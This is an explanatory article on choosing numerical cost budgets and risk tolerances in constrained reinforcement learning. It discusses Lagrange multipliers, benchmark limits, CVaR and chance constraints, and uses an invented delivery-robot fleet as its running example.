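# Choosing numerical cost budgets and risk tolerances for learning agents

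## What a cost budget and a risk tolerance are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and training makes actions that tend to bring high rewards more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Some agents can do harm while they pursue reward, so the designer may want to count the harm separately and choose a numerical limit for it, called the cost budget.

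A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and it gives the probability of each available action in each state of the world. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one game or one delivery trip, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Chance affects every episode, so training aims for a high average return over endless repetitions, written J_r(π) for a policy π. This average can't be observed directly, but the mean return over a sample of episodes is an unbiased estimate of it, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains.

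An agent that learns by trial and error will try bad actions. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of simulated environments for training safer agents, gives the example of a robot arm in a factory. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit a nearby worker. The agent can also keep taking a harmful action after training if that action gains more reward than it loses.

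### The constrained problem

The standard model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost function, which assigns a second number to each step. In the simplest case the cost is 1 when the agent does the harmful thing and 0 otherwise. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and the cost at step t. The problem is then

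$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies whose expected cost per episode is at most d. The number d is the cost budget, or limit. A policy that exceeds it is excluded, however much reward it earns. A task can have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. Many papers also discount later costs, so that a collision in the tenth minute counts for less than one in the first. If costs are summed without discounting, as above, and each harmful event has a cost of 1, d is the highest average number of harmful events allowed per episode.

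Average cost can be low even when a few episodes are very bad, so some designers add a risk tolerance. In a chance constraint, the tolerance is the maximum probability δ that an episode's cost exceeds a stated level. With conditional value at risk, it is the share α of worst episodes whose average cost the designers limit.

In some fields the limit comes from outside the model. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes ATM (Asynchronous Transfer Mode) data networks, where a user could make a contract with the network that guaranteed bounds on delay and lost data for the length of a session. An engineer modelling such a network could take the limits from the contract, but a designer who wants a robot to stop hitting people seldom has a document that specifies them.

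### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Most training algorithms maximise a single number and have no built-in way to obey a limit. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for cost and lets the size of the penalty adjust itself. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

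The inner bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. If it is positive, raising λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low, so no policy over budget can be optimal. If the policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and the minimum is at λ = 0, where only reward counts. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward within the budget.

Software reaches this point by alternating two steps. It first improves the policy on the combined signal r − λc, which any ordinary training algorithm can handle, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. Then it measures the average cost of recent episodes, Ĵ_c, and updates the multiplier with a small step size η:

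$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big).$$

For example, if the budget is 2, the measured average cost is 5, and the step size is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3, so each unit of cost subtracts more from the agent's score. The multiplier keeps rising while the average cost of each new batch of episodes stays above 2. It shrinks once the average falls below 2, but never goes below zero. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that share one cost budget, treats this rule as an idealised template because working algorithms rely on sampled estimates and often change the schedule of updates.

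The method works tolerably well in simulation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the Safety Gym post, trained simulated robots in 18 cluttered environments. They scaled the average excess over the limit so that PPO, a common training algorithm that doesn't take costs into account, scored 1. At the end of training, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier scored 0.026, though it gave up much of the reward, and a rival method that calculates its penalty from scratch at every update scored 0.593. The multiplier typically starts at zero, which lets the agent exceed the budget early in training, so the agent may have broken the budget while learning even if the finished policy stays within it.

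The same form is also used to train language models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from a scheme in which one model scores answers for helpfulness and another scores them for harmfulness. Training maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the expected harmfulness score at or below d.

### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

Instead of setting a limit d, a designer could choose a fixed penalty λ per unit of cost. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a fixed weight is a Lagrange multiplier that never updates. A designer who fixes λ accepts whatever amount of harm training produces, while one who fixes d leaves training to find the corresponding λ.

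OpenAI's post illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy even after fines. In the constrained version, the designer picks the outcome, an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

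Ray and colleagues make the general argument that there is no invertible map from a desired level of safety to the correct penalty, or at least none that a designer could check before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe, because standing still is the safest choice. The right value depends on how much reward the agent can gain by taking risks, which the designer finds out only by training it.

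Any fixed penalty for crashing a self-driving car implies a tolerated crash rate, whether or not its designer worked it out. Suppose a finished trip scores 1, a parked car scores 0 and a crash scores −10 (invented figures again). Driving then scores higher than parking if the car completes more than ten trips per crash, so the designer has in effect accepted a crash every eleventh trip. Knox and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on nine published reward functions. Seven of them scored a drive that ends in a crash halfway above leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still have scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the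 car drove acceptably. These results are good evidence that specialists can set a penalty without noticing the risk it implies, but they are poor evidence about cars on the road, because the reward functions come from research papers, one of them about a racing video game.

The designer also cannot look up the penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no safety standard that defines safety in a way a designer could apply to a reward function, and it describes the collision penalty in one common approach as set by hand. A limit has an advantage here because of its unit. Police forces and insurers count collisions, so a designer can compare a budget in collisions with their figures, which isn't possible with a penalty of −10.

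Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, extend the case beyond reinforcement learning. In one test, they required a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty values spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. More importantly, they argue that a stated level improves accountability, because outsiders can check and contest it as a claim about the system, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty also weakens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

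They also argue that in some problems no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Their example is minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty c·sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which is far more cautious than necessary. This objection is weaker in reinforcement learning, because an agent can choose at random between a bold policy and a cautious one and so reach any average cost in between. Theorists have shown that a CMDP therefore has a correct multiplier, provided some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. But at that multiplier the bold and cautious policies may score the same, so a fixed penalty gives training no reason to settle on the mixture that meets the budget. The main reason to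 use limits in reinforcement learning is therefore that, although a suitable penalty may well exist, nobody knows it beforehand.

A penalty is sometimes the better tool. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a hard limit draws too sharp a line when the quantity is a soft preference, or a proxy for something else with no clear threshold of its own. A deeper objection, which Ray and colleagues raise themselves, is that constraints only move the difficulty to the cost function, which someone still has to write and may get wrong. They answer that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" holds whatever the robot's job is, and that agents could learn cost functions from human judgements as they already learn rewards. This is a fair answer to the question of what to count as a cost, but it doesn't address how much of that cost to allow.

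### The number that remains

Ray and colleagues call each limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", and they leave the threshold out of Safety Gym's environments because they consider it the human designer's choice. A hyperparameter is a setting that people fix before training, such as the step size η. The word fits a safety limit awkwardly, because engineers ordinarily tune hyperparameters until the results improve, and a limit that someone loosens until the reward looks good no longer limits anything. Later papers have changed the wording more than the substance. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), d is a "predefined safety threshold", and in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a small language model under a harm limit, it is a "prescribed threshold". Neither phrase specifies who chose the threshold or on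 what basis.

In this invented example, a company runs delivery robots on a town's pavements, and each trip is one episode. The robots earn reward for deliveries and incur cost when they touch a pedestrian. The figures below are also invented.

| Input (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Robots in the fleet | 1,000 |
| Trips per year, whole fleet | 3 million |
| Residents of the town | 50,000 |
| Cost of each contact with a pedestrian | 1 |
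| Contacts that cause a serious injury | 1 in 1,000 |
| Contacts that cause a death | 1 in 100,000 |

Here d is the maximum average number of pedestrian contacts per trip that the fleet may cause. Ray and colleagues suggest that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit corresponds to that point. For these robots, the point is hard to identify. Most contacts are harmless bumps, but under the figures used here every contact carries the same small chance of an injury or a death, so avoiding any contact removes that chance. The facts about the fleet do not determine a single value for d.

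The company's engineers can enter any number as the budget, and the multiplier will push the agent towards it. Whoever has to defend that number will need to say what evidence, precedent or principle could show that this budget is acceptable and a larger one is not. They will also need to say who may choose it, when the company collects the delivery fees and the residents suffer the knocks.

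## How researchers pick the limit today

Researchers usually set the limit by hand. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) list this as a weakness of the CMDP because the threshold "often requires much tuning" and draws on prior knowledge of the environment. They add that the threshold is usually above zero, which allows the agent to do some harm by design. They had a reason to stress these difficulties because they were proposing a rival method, but other groups' papers support their claims.

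When researchers tune a limit, the value they settle on depends on their rule for when to stop. Some keep the number that an earlier benchmark used. Others look at how the agent behaves without a limit, whether it can still learn the task with one, or which actions came before failures.

### A shared default

Ray and colleagues trained every constrained agent in their Safety Gym experiments with a limit of 25. They list this figure alongside other training settings, such as network size and the number of steps per batch, and give no reason for it.

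Every episode in these experiments lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does anything unsafe adds a cost of 1. A limit of 25 therefore lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time, on average, touching things it should avoid or standing in forbidden areas. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one signal. Pressing a wrong button adds the same cost as hitting a moving object, and doing both in the same step still adds only 1.

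A single limit suits a comparison of algorithms. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, whatever their rewards. The level of the limit can therefore affect which algorithm ranks first. Across the 18 environments, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the rival method that recalculates its penalty at every update, earned 78% of the reward of unconstrained PPO, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 24%. CPO still ranks lower because its agents exceeded the limit of 25. Under a much looser limit, they would have complied, and their higher reward might have put CPO first.

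The paper also gives evidence that 25 isn't the saturation point by which Ray and colleagues justify limits in general. To measure harm during training, they prefer to count all cost rather than only the excess over the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal amounts of risk. If 25 were a saturation point, cost below it would carry hardly any risk, and they could have left it out.

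The same limit also reduces reward more on some tasks than on others. PPO with a multiplier kept 35% of the unconstrained reward in the nine environments with fewer obstacles and 13% in the nine crowded ones. A four-legged robot, which had to learn to walk as well as avoid obstacles, kept none of it. Ray and colleagues attribute the walking robot's failure to the learning algorithms. They may be right, but they tested only a limit of 25, which may have been too strict for that robot.

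### Half of what an unconstrained agent does

Another approach sets the limit relative to how an unconstrained agent behaves. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) used it in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* to test FOCOPS, their algorithm for constrained training, on six simulated robots that had to move as well as possible under a speed limit. For each robot, they trained an ordinary PPO agent for a million samples, measured its speed, and set the limit at 50% of that. The limits range from 20.14 for a humanoid to 151.99 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. The decimals come from measuring the agents' speeds and don't imply that anyone knows the safe speed that precisely.

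This rule is sensible for an experiment. The limit is sure to restrict the agent, since the unconstrained agent goes twice as fast, and it slows robots with very different natural speeds by a similar proportion. An algorithm that ignores cost can't easily stay within the limit by luck.

The rule is awkward as a basis for a real limit, because the more harm an agent would do without a limit, the more harm the rule allows. Suppose the delivery company trains its robots with no budget and finds that they touch 0.4 pedestrians per trip (an invented figure, like those that follow). Half of that is a budget of 0.2. Over 3 million trips a year, this budget allows 600,000 contacts and, at the injury rate assumed earlier, 600 serious injuries. If the company now rewards fast delivery more, the unconstrained robots may touch 0.8 pedestrians per trip, and the budget doubles to 0.4 even though nothing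 about the pedestrians has changed. Longer training can also raise the limit, because the agent may learn to run faster, and the limit is half its speed.

Zhang and colleagues also apply the limit loosely. On HalfCheetah, a rival algorithm earned slightly more reward than FOCOPS, but they note that it exceeded the limit by nearly 9%. On a swimming robot, FOCOPS averaged a cost of 25.29 against a limit of 24.52, about 3% over, and they accept this as approximate compliance. The smaller excess is within the margin of error, so treating the two results differently is defensible when comparing algorithms. An operator with a binding limit would need to decide beforehand how much excess counts as a breach.

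### Limits fitted to the difficulty of the task

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set different limits for different tasks. The paper is mainly about learning a constraint from people's comparisons, but its tests also needed limits. They used six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark similar to Safety Gym. In three of them, a robot runs or walks and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a set speed, and the limit is 5. In the other three, it moves among obstacles and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The limit is 20 for Goal, where the robot only has to reach a target, 35 for Push, where it must also move a box, and 40 for Button, where it must press the right button while other objects move around it. The harder navigation tasks therefore allow more collisions.

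Li and colleagues call this a standard protocol. They argue that a uniform limit often makes a test uninformative, because a loose limit doesn't constrain the agent on an easy task and a tight one makes a hard task infeasible. To check this, they reran all six tasks with a limit of 20. The table shows the results for PPO with a multiplier, which had access to the true costs.

| Task | Fitted limit | Reward at fitted limit | Cost at fitted limit | Reward at limit 20 | Cost at limit 20 |
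|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 4.82 | 2,803 | 20.78 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 4.88 | 3,075 | 19.54 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 5.03 | 6,248 | 19.68 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 20.70 | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 1.81 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 | 2.62 | 18.50 |

The rerun supports the claim that a limit of 20 makes Push and Button much harder to do well, but Li and colleagues overstate the effect by reporting returns near zero for all methods and no way to tell the methods apart. In their figures, PPO with a multiplier kept 38% of its reward on Push and 29% on Button. The methods also remained partly distinguishable, since one of them exceeded the limit on both tasks, with costs of 28.21 and 25.72.

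The first three rows are a problem for the other half of their argument. For the running and walking robots, a limit of 20 is four times as loose as the fitted one. Their cost rose to about 20 in every case, while their reward rose by 7% or less. If the limit had been vacuous, the robots would have earned all the reward they could at a cost well below 20. Because the multiplier shrinks whenever cost is under the limit, the agent has little reason to leave any of its allowance unused, even if the extra harm gains it almost nothing. An agent given a real limit is therefore likely to use most of it.

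Fitting the limit to a task's difficulty keeps the task learnable, which a benchmark needs, but the same rule would make little sense for a delivery robot on a pavement. A crowded market is harder for the robot than an empty street, so the rule would allow more collisions in the market, where there are more people to hit. A larger budget there might be justified if, for instance, the market's customers depended on the deliveries, but not just because the job is harder.

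### Cutoffs from labelled attempts

Some systems apply a threshold to each action instead of a budget to each episode. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes a safety layer for a robot arm that learns by trial and error. Before each action, a neural network called a safety critic estimates the chance that the action will lead to a violation later, and how poorly the training data support that estimate. If either number reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm away from danger. Shithil and Liu tested the layer on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on a real arm that plugs in a USB connector.

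To choose the thresholds, Shithil and Liu collected 50 successful and 50 failed attempts at each task. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones, leaving out pairs that would accept or reject nearly everything. The thresholds for predicted risk were 0.44 for the blocks, 0.61 for the nut and 0.65 for the USB connector, and they stayed fixed from then on.

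This method has a firmer basis than copying a default because it uses evidence about harm. Researchers record which attempts failed and set the threshold where actions start to resemble those that led to failure. This doesn't show that the remaining failures are tolerable. If the critic's score is read as a probability, a threshold of 0.65 lets the arm take an action with a 60% chance of ending in a violation, provided the critic has enough data behind its estimate. Nobody would defend that as a tolerance for injuring a person, so the number makes sense only as a position on the critic's own scale.

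Where safe and unsafe actions overlap on that scale, any threshold also trades missed failures against false alarms. Shithil and Liu do not specify how they weighed the two. A surgeon and a warehouse manager might weigh them very differently, and would then choose different thresholds from the same 100 attempts.

When the researchers changed both thresholds by 20%, the success rate changed by less than 8% on the blocks, 9% on the nut and 5% on the USB connector. They conclude that the system doesn't depend on a narrow choice of values. This suggests the arm would still be useful with somewhat different thresholds, but they don't report how the number of unsafe events changed, which is what the thresholds are meant to control. A looser threshold could barely affect the success rate and still cause much more damage.

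At the chosen thresholds, the real arm averaged 15 unsafe events, such as pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area, in each three-hour training session. The same learning algorithm averaged 56 without the safety layer. The calibration does not establish whether 15 is few enough, and it may not hold in new conditions. On the USB task, the critic caught 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar surroundings, but 57% after Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

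### Starting strict and loosening

A designer can also start with a very strict limit and gradually loosen it. This suits research on side effects, where the designer often can't list every kind of damage in advance. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli penalise an agent for actions that change its ability to pursue other goals, whether or not those actions help with its main task. With this kind of penalty, the designer can begin with a weight so heavy that the agent does almost nothing, then lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. With a budget, the designer can train the agent with d near zero, then raise d until the agent completes the task.

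Starting with a tight limit and loosening it should do less harm than the reverse if training takes place in the real world, because the early agents are cautious. The advantage is smaller if each round trains a new agent from scratch, since every new agent may exceed its budget early on. Starting tight also lets the designer stop before the agent starts to cause harm for small gains. On the three running and walking tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment, a limit of 5 already yielded at least 93% of the reward available at 20, so a designer who started at 5 would have had little reason to raise it.

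The result of this search depends on what the designer counts as "useful". On Push, a limit of 20 yielded a reward of 1.81 and a limit of 35 yielded 4.77. A designer satisfied with 1.81 would stop at 20, while one who wanted 4 would keep raising the limit and accept more collisions. The search also has no upper bound. If delivery robots can't get through the market without bumping into someone on every tenth trip, the designer will keep raising the budget until it reaches 0.1 contacts per trip and the robots work. The search finds the least harm, among the budgets tried, at which the job gets done. To judge whether the job is worth that harm, the designer needs a ceiling from some other source and must be willing to abandon the task if the search reaches it.

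### What a benchmark limit is for

None of these methods accounts for how bad the harm is, who suffers it or what they get in return, so none can show that the harm is acceptable. Suppose a robot keeps hitting a cardboard box, and the box is replaced by a child of the same size and weight who moves in the same way. The benchmark default is still 25. The unconstrained agent hits the child as often as it hit the box, so a limit set at half its cost stays the same, and the task is no easier or harder to learn. A safety critic receives the same labelled failures, and a search that starts with a strict budget stops at the same value as before, unless the designer changes their mind about what counts as useful.

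Accounting for severity in the cost function, by assigning each contact with the child a cost of 1,000 instead of 1, doesn't help much. A limit set at half the unconstrained cost would also rise a thousandfold, so the robot would hit the child as often as before. The same would happen if someone raised the limit until the task became learnable. Under a fixed default limit of 25, the robot would become far more cautious, but how cautious would depend on the choice of 1,000, which needs its own justification.

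The researchers' better reply is that they never meant these numbers to justify anything. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them, and they left the threshold to the designer of each system. Li and colleagues scaled their limits to make the evaluation informative. This is a fair defence, because a test of algorithms needs a limit that some of them can meet and others can't. It would be odd to demand an ethical argument for how many collisions a simulated robot may have.

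The defence applies to the benchmark but not to a company that borrows from it. Ray and colleagues developed Safety Gym because they expected agents to start training in the real world, where mistakes can hurt people. An engineering team that adopts one of these algorithms will find published values for the network size, the batch size and d in the same paragraph. Copying an unsuitable network size may make the team's robots learn badly, which the engineers will probably notice. But if they copy d, the robots may perform well while causing a number of collisions that nobody has judged acceptable.

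## Choosing what the limit measures

A budget of 25 could apply to the average episode, to nearly every episode, to the average of the worst episodes, or to every moment of every episode. A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another, even when the number is the same. The designer therefore has to decide what the limit applies to before choosing the number.

### Four forms

Let C be the total cost of one episode. With d as the limit in each case, the four forms are

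$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Expected cost:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[C]\le d\\
\text{Chance constraint:}\quad & \Pr(C>d)\le\delta\\
\text{CVaR:}\quad & \min_z\Big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-z)\big]\Big\}\le d\\
\text{Anytime constraint:}\quad & \Pr\big(c_1+\dots+c_t\le d\ \text{for every } t\big)=1
\end{aligned}
$$

The expected-cost form is the ordinary CMDP limit. The other two forms each require a second number, which is δ for a chance constraint and α for CVaR. In the CVaR formula, z is a cutoff between ordinary and bad episodes. The expression is smallest when z is set where the worst α share of episodes begins, and it then equals the average cost of that share.

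McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the fourth form, in which the running total may never exceed the budget. If costs can't be negative, the total is highest at the end, so the rule only forbids episodes that cost more than d in total. If costs can be negative, the rule also forbids episodes that exceed d partway through but finish within it. Suppose a car starts with a full 50-litre tank, needs 60 litres for a journey and can take on 30 at a filling station along the way. Its net use would be only 30 litres, but if the station is more than 50 litres into the journey, the car runs out of fuel before reaching it.

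The form of the limit matters a lot because policies with the same average cost can carry different risks of a large cost. For example, two hypothetical policies both average a cost of 2 per episode. Policy A costs 2 in every episode, while policy B costs 0 in 98% of episodes and 100 in the other 2%.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 2 | 2, passes | 2, passes |
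| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 0%, passes | 2%, passes |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 25 | 0%, passes | 2%, fails |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 1 | 100%, fails | 2%, passes |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 25 | 2, passes | 20, passes |
| Worst 5% of episodes average at most 25 | 2, passes | 40, fails |
| Running total never above 25 | passes | fails |

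Out of every 100 of B's episodes, the worst ten include two that cost 100 and eight that cost 0, so they average 20. The worst five include the same two and average 40. Under a CVaR limit of 25, the same behaviour from B therefore passes if α is 8% or more and fails if α is smaller.

In the fourth row, a chance constraint with a low cost level rejects the steady policy and accepts the erratic one, so the forms don't simply run from lenient to strict. A chance constraint also ignores how far an episode's cost exceeds that level. If B's bad episodes cost 10,000 instead of 100, B would still pass at a tolerance of 5%, although its average cost would rise from 2 to 200.

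If these costs were pedestrian contacts, A and B would cause the same number of contacts a year and, at the injury rates assumed earlier, the same number of injuries. Someone who prefers A must therefore care about something other than the total, such as how many people one trip can hurt. An expected-cost limit can't reflect that preference.

The names of the forms can also mislead. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) covers all four kinds of requirement with one training method, but its "CVaR" constraint limits the average excess over a maximum cost d, E[max(0, C − d)]. With d = 25, B exceeds the maximum by 75 in 2% of episodes, so its average excess is 1.5. An engineer who mistook 1.5 for a tail average would greatly underestimate the cost of B's worst episodes. The formula above implies that the tail average is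 at most d plus the average excess divided by α. For B at 5%, this bound is 25 + 1.5/0.05 = 55, and the true value is 40.

### Averages over starting points

An expected-cost limit also averages over starting situations. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) objects that such a limit allows some situations to be unsafe if others are safe enough to offset them. The researchers trained simulated robots on two Safety Gym tasks and required that at most 10% of steps be dangerous. During training on one task, they estimated the future cost from each state in a batch. Under a standard method with a single multiplier, the estimates clustered around the limit, and about half exceeded it.

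Those estimates came from a neural network that was still learning, so the tests of the finished policies are better evidence. In the other task, PPO with a multiplier averaged 9.8% dangerous steps, within the 10% limit, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit. This is to be expected when a method lets the average rise to the limit, because about half of the episodes will exceed it if they vary fairly evenly around their average.

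Ma and colleagues' own method learns a separate multiplier for each starting state s and aims for

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]\le d\quad\text{for every feasible } s,$$

where γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later costs. Only 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes exceeded 10% in the two tasks. However, the method also cut the average share of dangerous steps to about 6%, and it earned less reward than PPO with a multiplier in both tasks. Some of the improvement may come from the lower average and not from the new form of limit. The comparison can't separate the two effects because every rival aimed for 10%.

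The word "feasible" is necessary because no policy can be safe from every starting point. In their braking example, a car can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead under any policy. A limit for each state can apply only in states where some policy can meet it, and the designer needs another way to keep the car out of the others.

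The delivery company could protect particular streets by setting a limit for each state. Suppose half the trips start beside a school and average 0.03 contacts per trip, while the other half start on a quiet road and average 0.01. The fleet as a whole meets a limit of 0.02, but trips from the school exceed it by 50%. CVaR might not reveal this, because it is calculated from the fleet's worst episodes, regardless of street.

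### Spendable budgets and firm limits

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on harm that adds up over time from limits that apply at each step. A cumulative budget suits fuel or total exposure, where using less now leaves more for later. It is less suitable for the force on a walker's joints, since a gentle step now doesn't make up for overloading a knee later.

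Milosevic and colleagues propose a constraint on "survival" for such cases. Each violation multiplies the probability that the episode continues to count by e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ is a severity setting, not the Lagrange multiplier. The designer then sets a minimum overall probability of survival. With λ = 0.1 and no discounting, policy A survives with probability e^(−0.2), or 82%, and policy B with probability 98%. A minimum of 90% would reject A and accept B. Raising the cost of B's bad episodes to 10,000 would leave its survival probability at 98%, because those episodes already had almost no chance of surviving. They prove that, in general, the survival probability can stay fixed while expected cost grows without bound. They also state that their method doesn't guarantee safety at any single step.

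An anytime constraint gives a guarantee for every episode, but its effect on reward is less predictable. Jiang and colleagues give a small example with three routes. Two of them each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If no episode may cost more than 4, the agent must always take the third route and earns 3. If only the average cost must stay at or below 4, the agent can take one of the costlier routes half the time and the third route otherwise, which averages a reward of 5.5.

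Raising the limit from 4.99 to 5 increases the best possible reward from 7.975 to 8 under the average form. Under the anytime form, the best possible reward jumps from 3 to 8 because the costly routes become legal. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps can occur whenever a limit must hold with certainty. A designer who uses the anytime form should check limits slightly above and below the chosen one, since a small error in measuring cost could rule out the only useful policy.

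McMahan and Zhu show that replacing the anytime form with an ordinary expected-cost limit, lowered until no episode exceeds the real budget, can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the budget. The agent needs to know how much cost it has already incurred, so that it can take a risk early in a low-cost episode and avoid the same risk late in a high-cost one. Finding the best such policy is computationally hard in general, and McMahan and Zhu's fast approximation may exceed the budget by a small margin that the designer chooses. An operator with a strict budget would have to enter a lower number to leave room for that margin.

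### What can justify α and δ

Researchers sometimes set α for convenience. *Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training robots with expert demonstrations, used an α of 0.25 for one algorithm to distinguish it from CPO, which limits average cost. It used 1.0 for another algorithm because that algorithm performed poorly at 0.25. At α = 1 the "worst share" contains every episode, so the constraint is just a limit on average cost. A designer who did the same for a robot on a pavement would remove the protection against bad episodes to improve performance.

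A more principled approach starts from rules that any sensible risk measure should obey. Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out four such rules for finance in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). If one policy costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a guaranteed cost of 5 must raise the risk by 5, and doubling every cost must double the risk. The risk of two activities together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) that the risk measures robots use should obey these rules too, along with two others that are more technical.

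The rules exclude some popular measures, including average cost plus variance. Under that measure, a policy that always costs 10 scores 10, while a policy that costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability scores 5 + 25 = 30. A robot that scores risk this way would reject the second policy, even though it never costs more than the first and costs less half the time.

Chance constraints conflict with the rule about combined activities. Suppose each half of a delivery trip has an independent 4% chance of costing 100, and the company tolerates a 5% chance of any cost above 25 (again, invented figures). Each half meets the limit on its own, but the whole trip has a 7.8% chance of at least one such cost, so it fails. The company could therefore make its robots compliant by counting every trip as two episodes. With CVaR at 5%, each half has a risk of 80 and the whole trip has a risk of about 103,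 which is less than the sum of 160. If a designer divides a CVaR limit among the parts of a task and every part stays within its share, the whole task also stays within the limit.

This is a good reason to prefer CVaR when costs vary widely in size. It matters less when an episode either fails or doesn't, so that C can only be 0 or 1. The probability of failure then equals the expected cost, and a chance constraint omits no information about severity.

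However, the rules do not determine α. CVaR obeys all of them at every α, as do average cost and worst-case cost. For policy B, the measures that obey the rules give values from 2 to 100. The rules also do not set the limit that the chosen measure must meet. One rule, that doubling every cost doubles the risk, is open to dispute. A person who thinks an accident with ten victims is more than ten times as bad as an accident with one will not accept it.

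Bank regulation offers a precedent for a specific α. In *Minimum Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (2019), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, requires banks that use internal models for market risk to calculate expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at the 97.5% level. In the notation used here, that is α = 0.025. The earlier rules used value at risk at 99%, the loss that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time. When the committee proposed the change in 2013, it said the new level would capture a broadly similar amount of risk. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

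The committee thus picked 97.5% largely to match a number already in use. That was sensible for banks, which had years of experience with the old standard and hold capital to absorb losses. A robot company has no such history, and its capital can't undo a pedestrian's injury. At α = 0.025, policy B has a CVaR of 80 and fails a limit of 25, but the Basel rules give no reason to apply that test to a robot.

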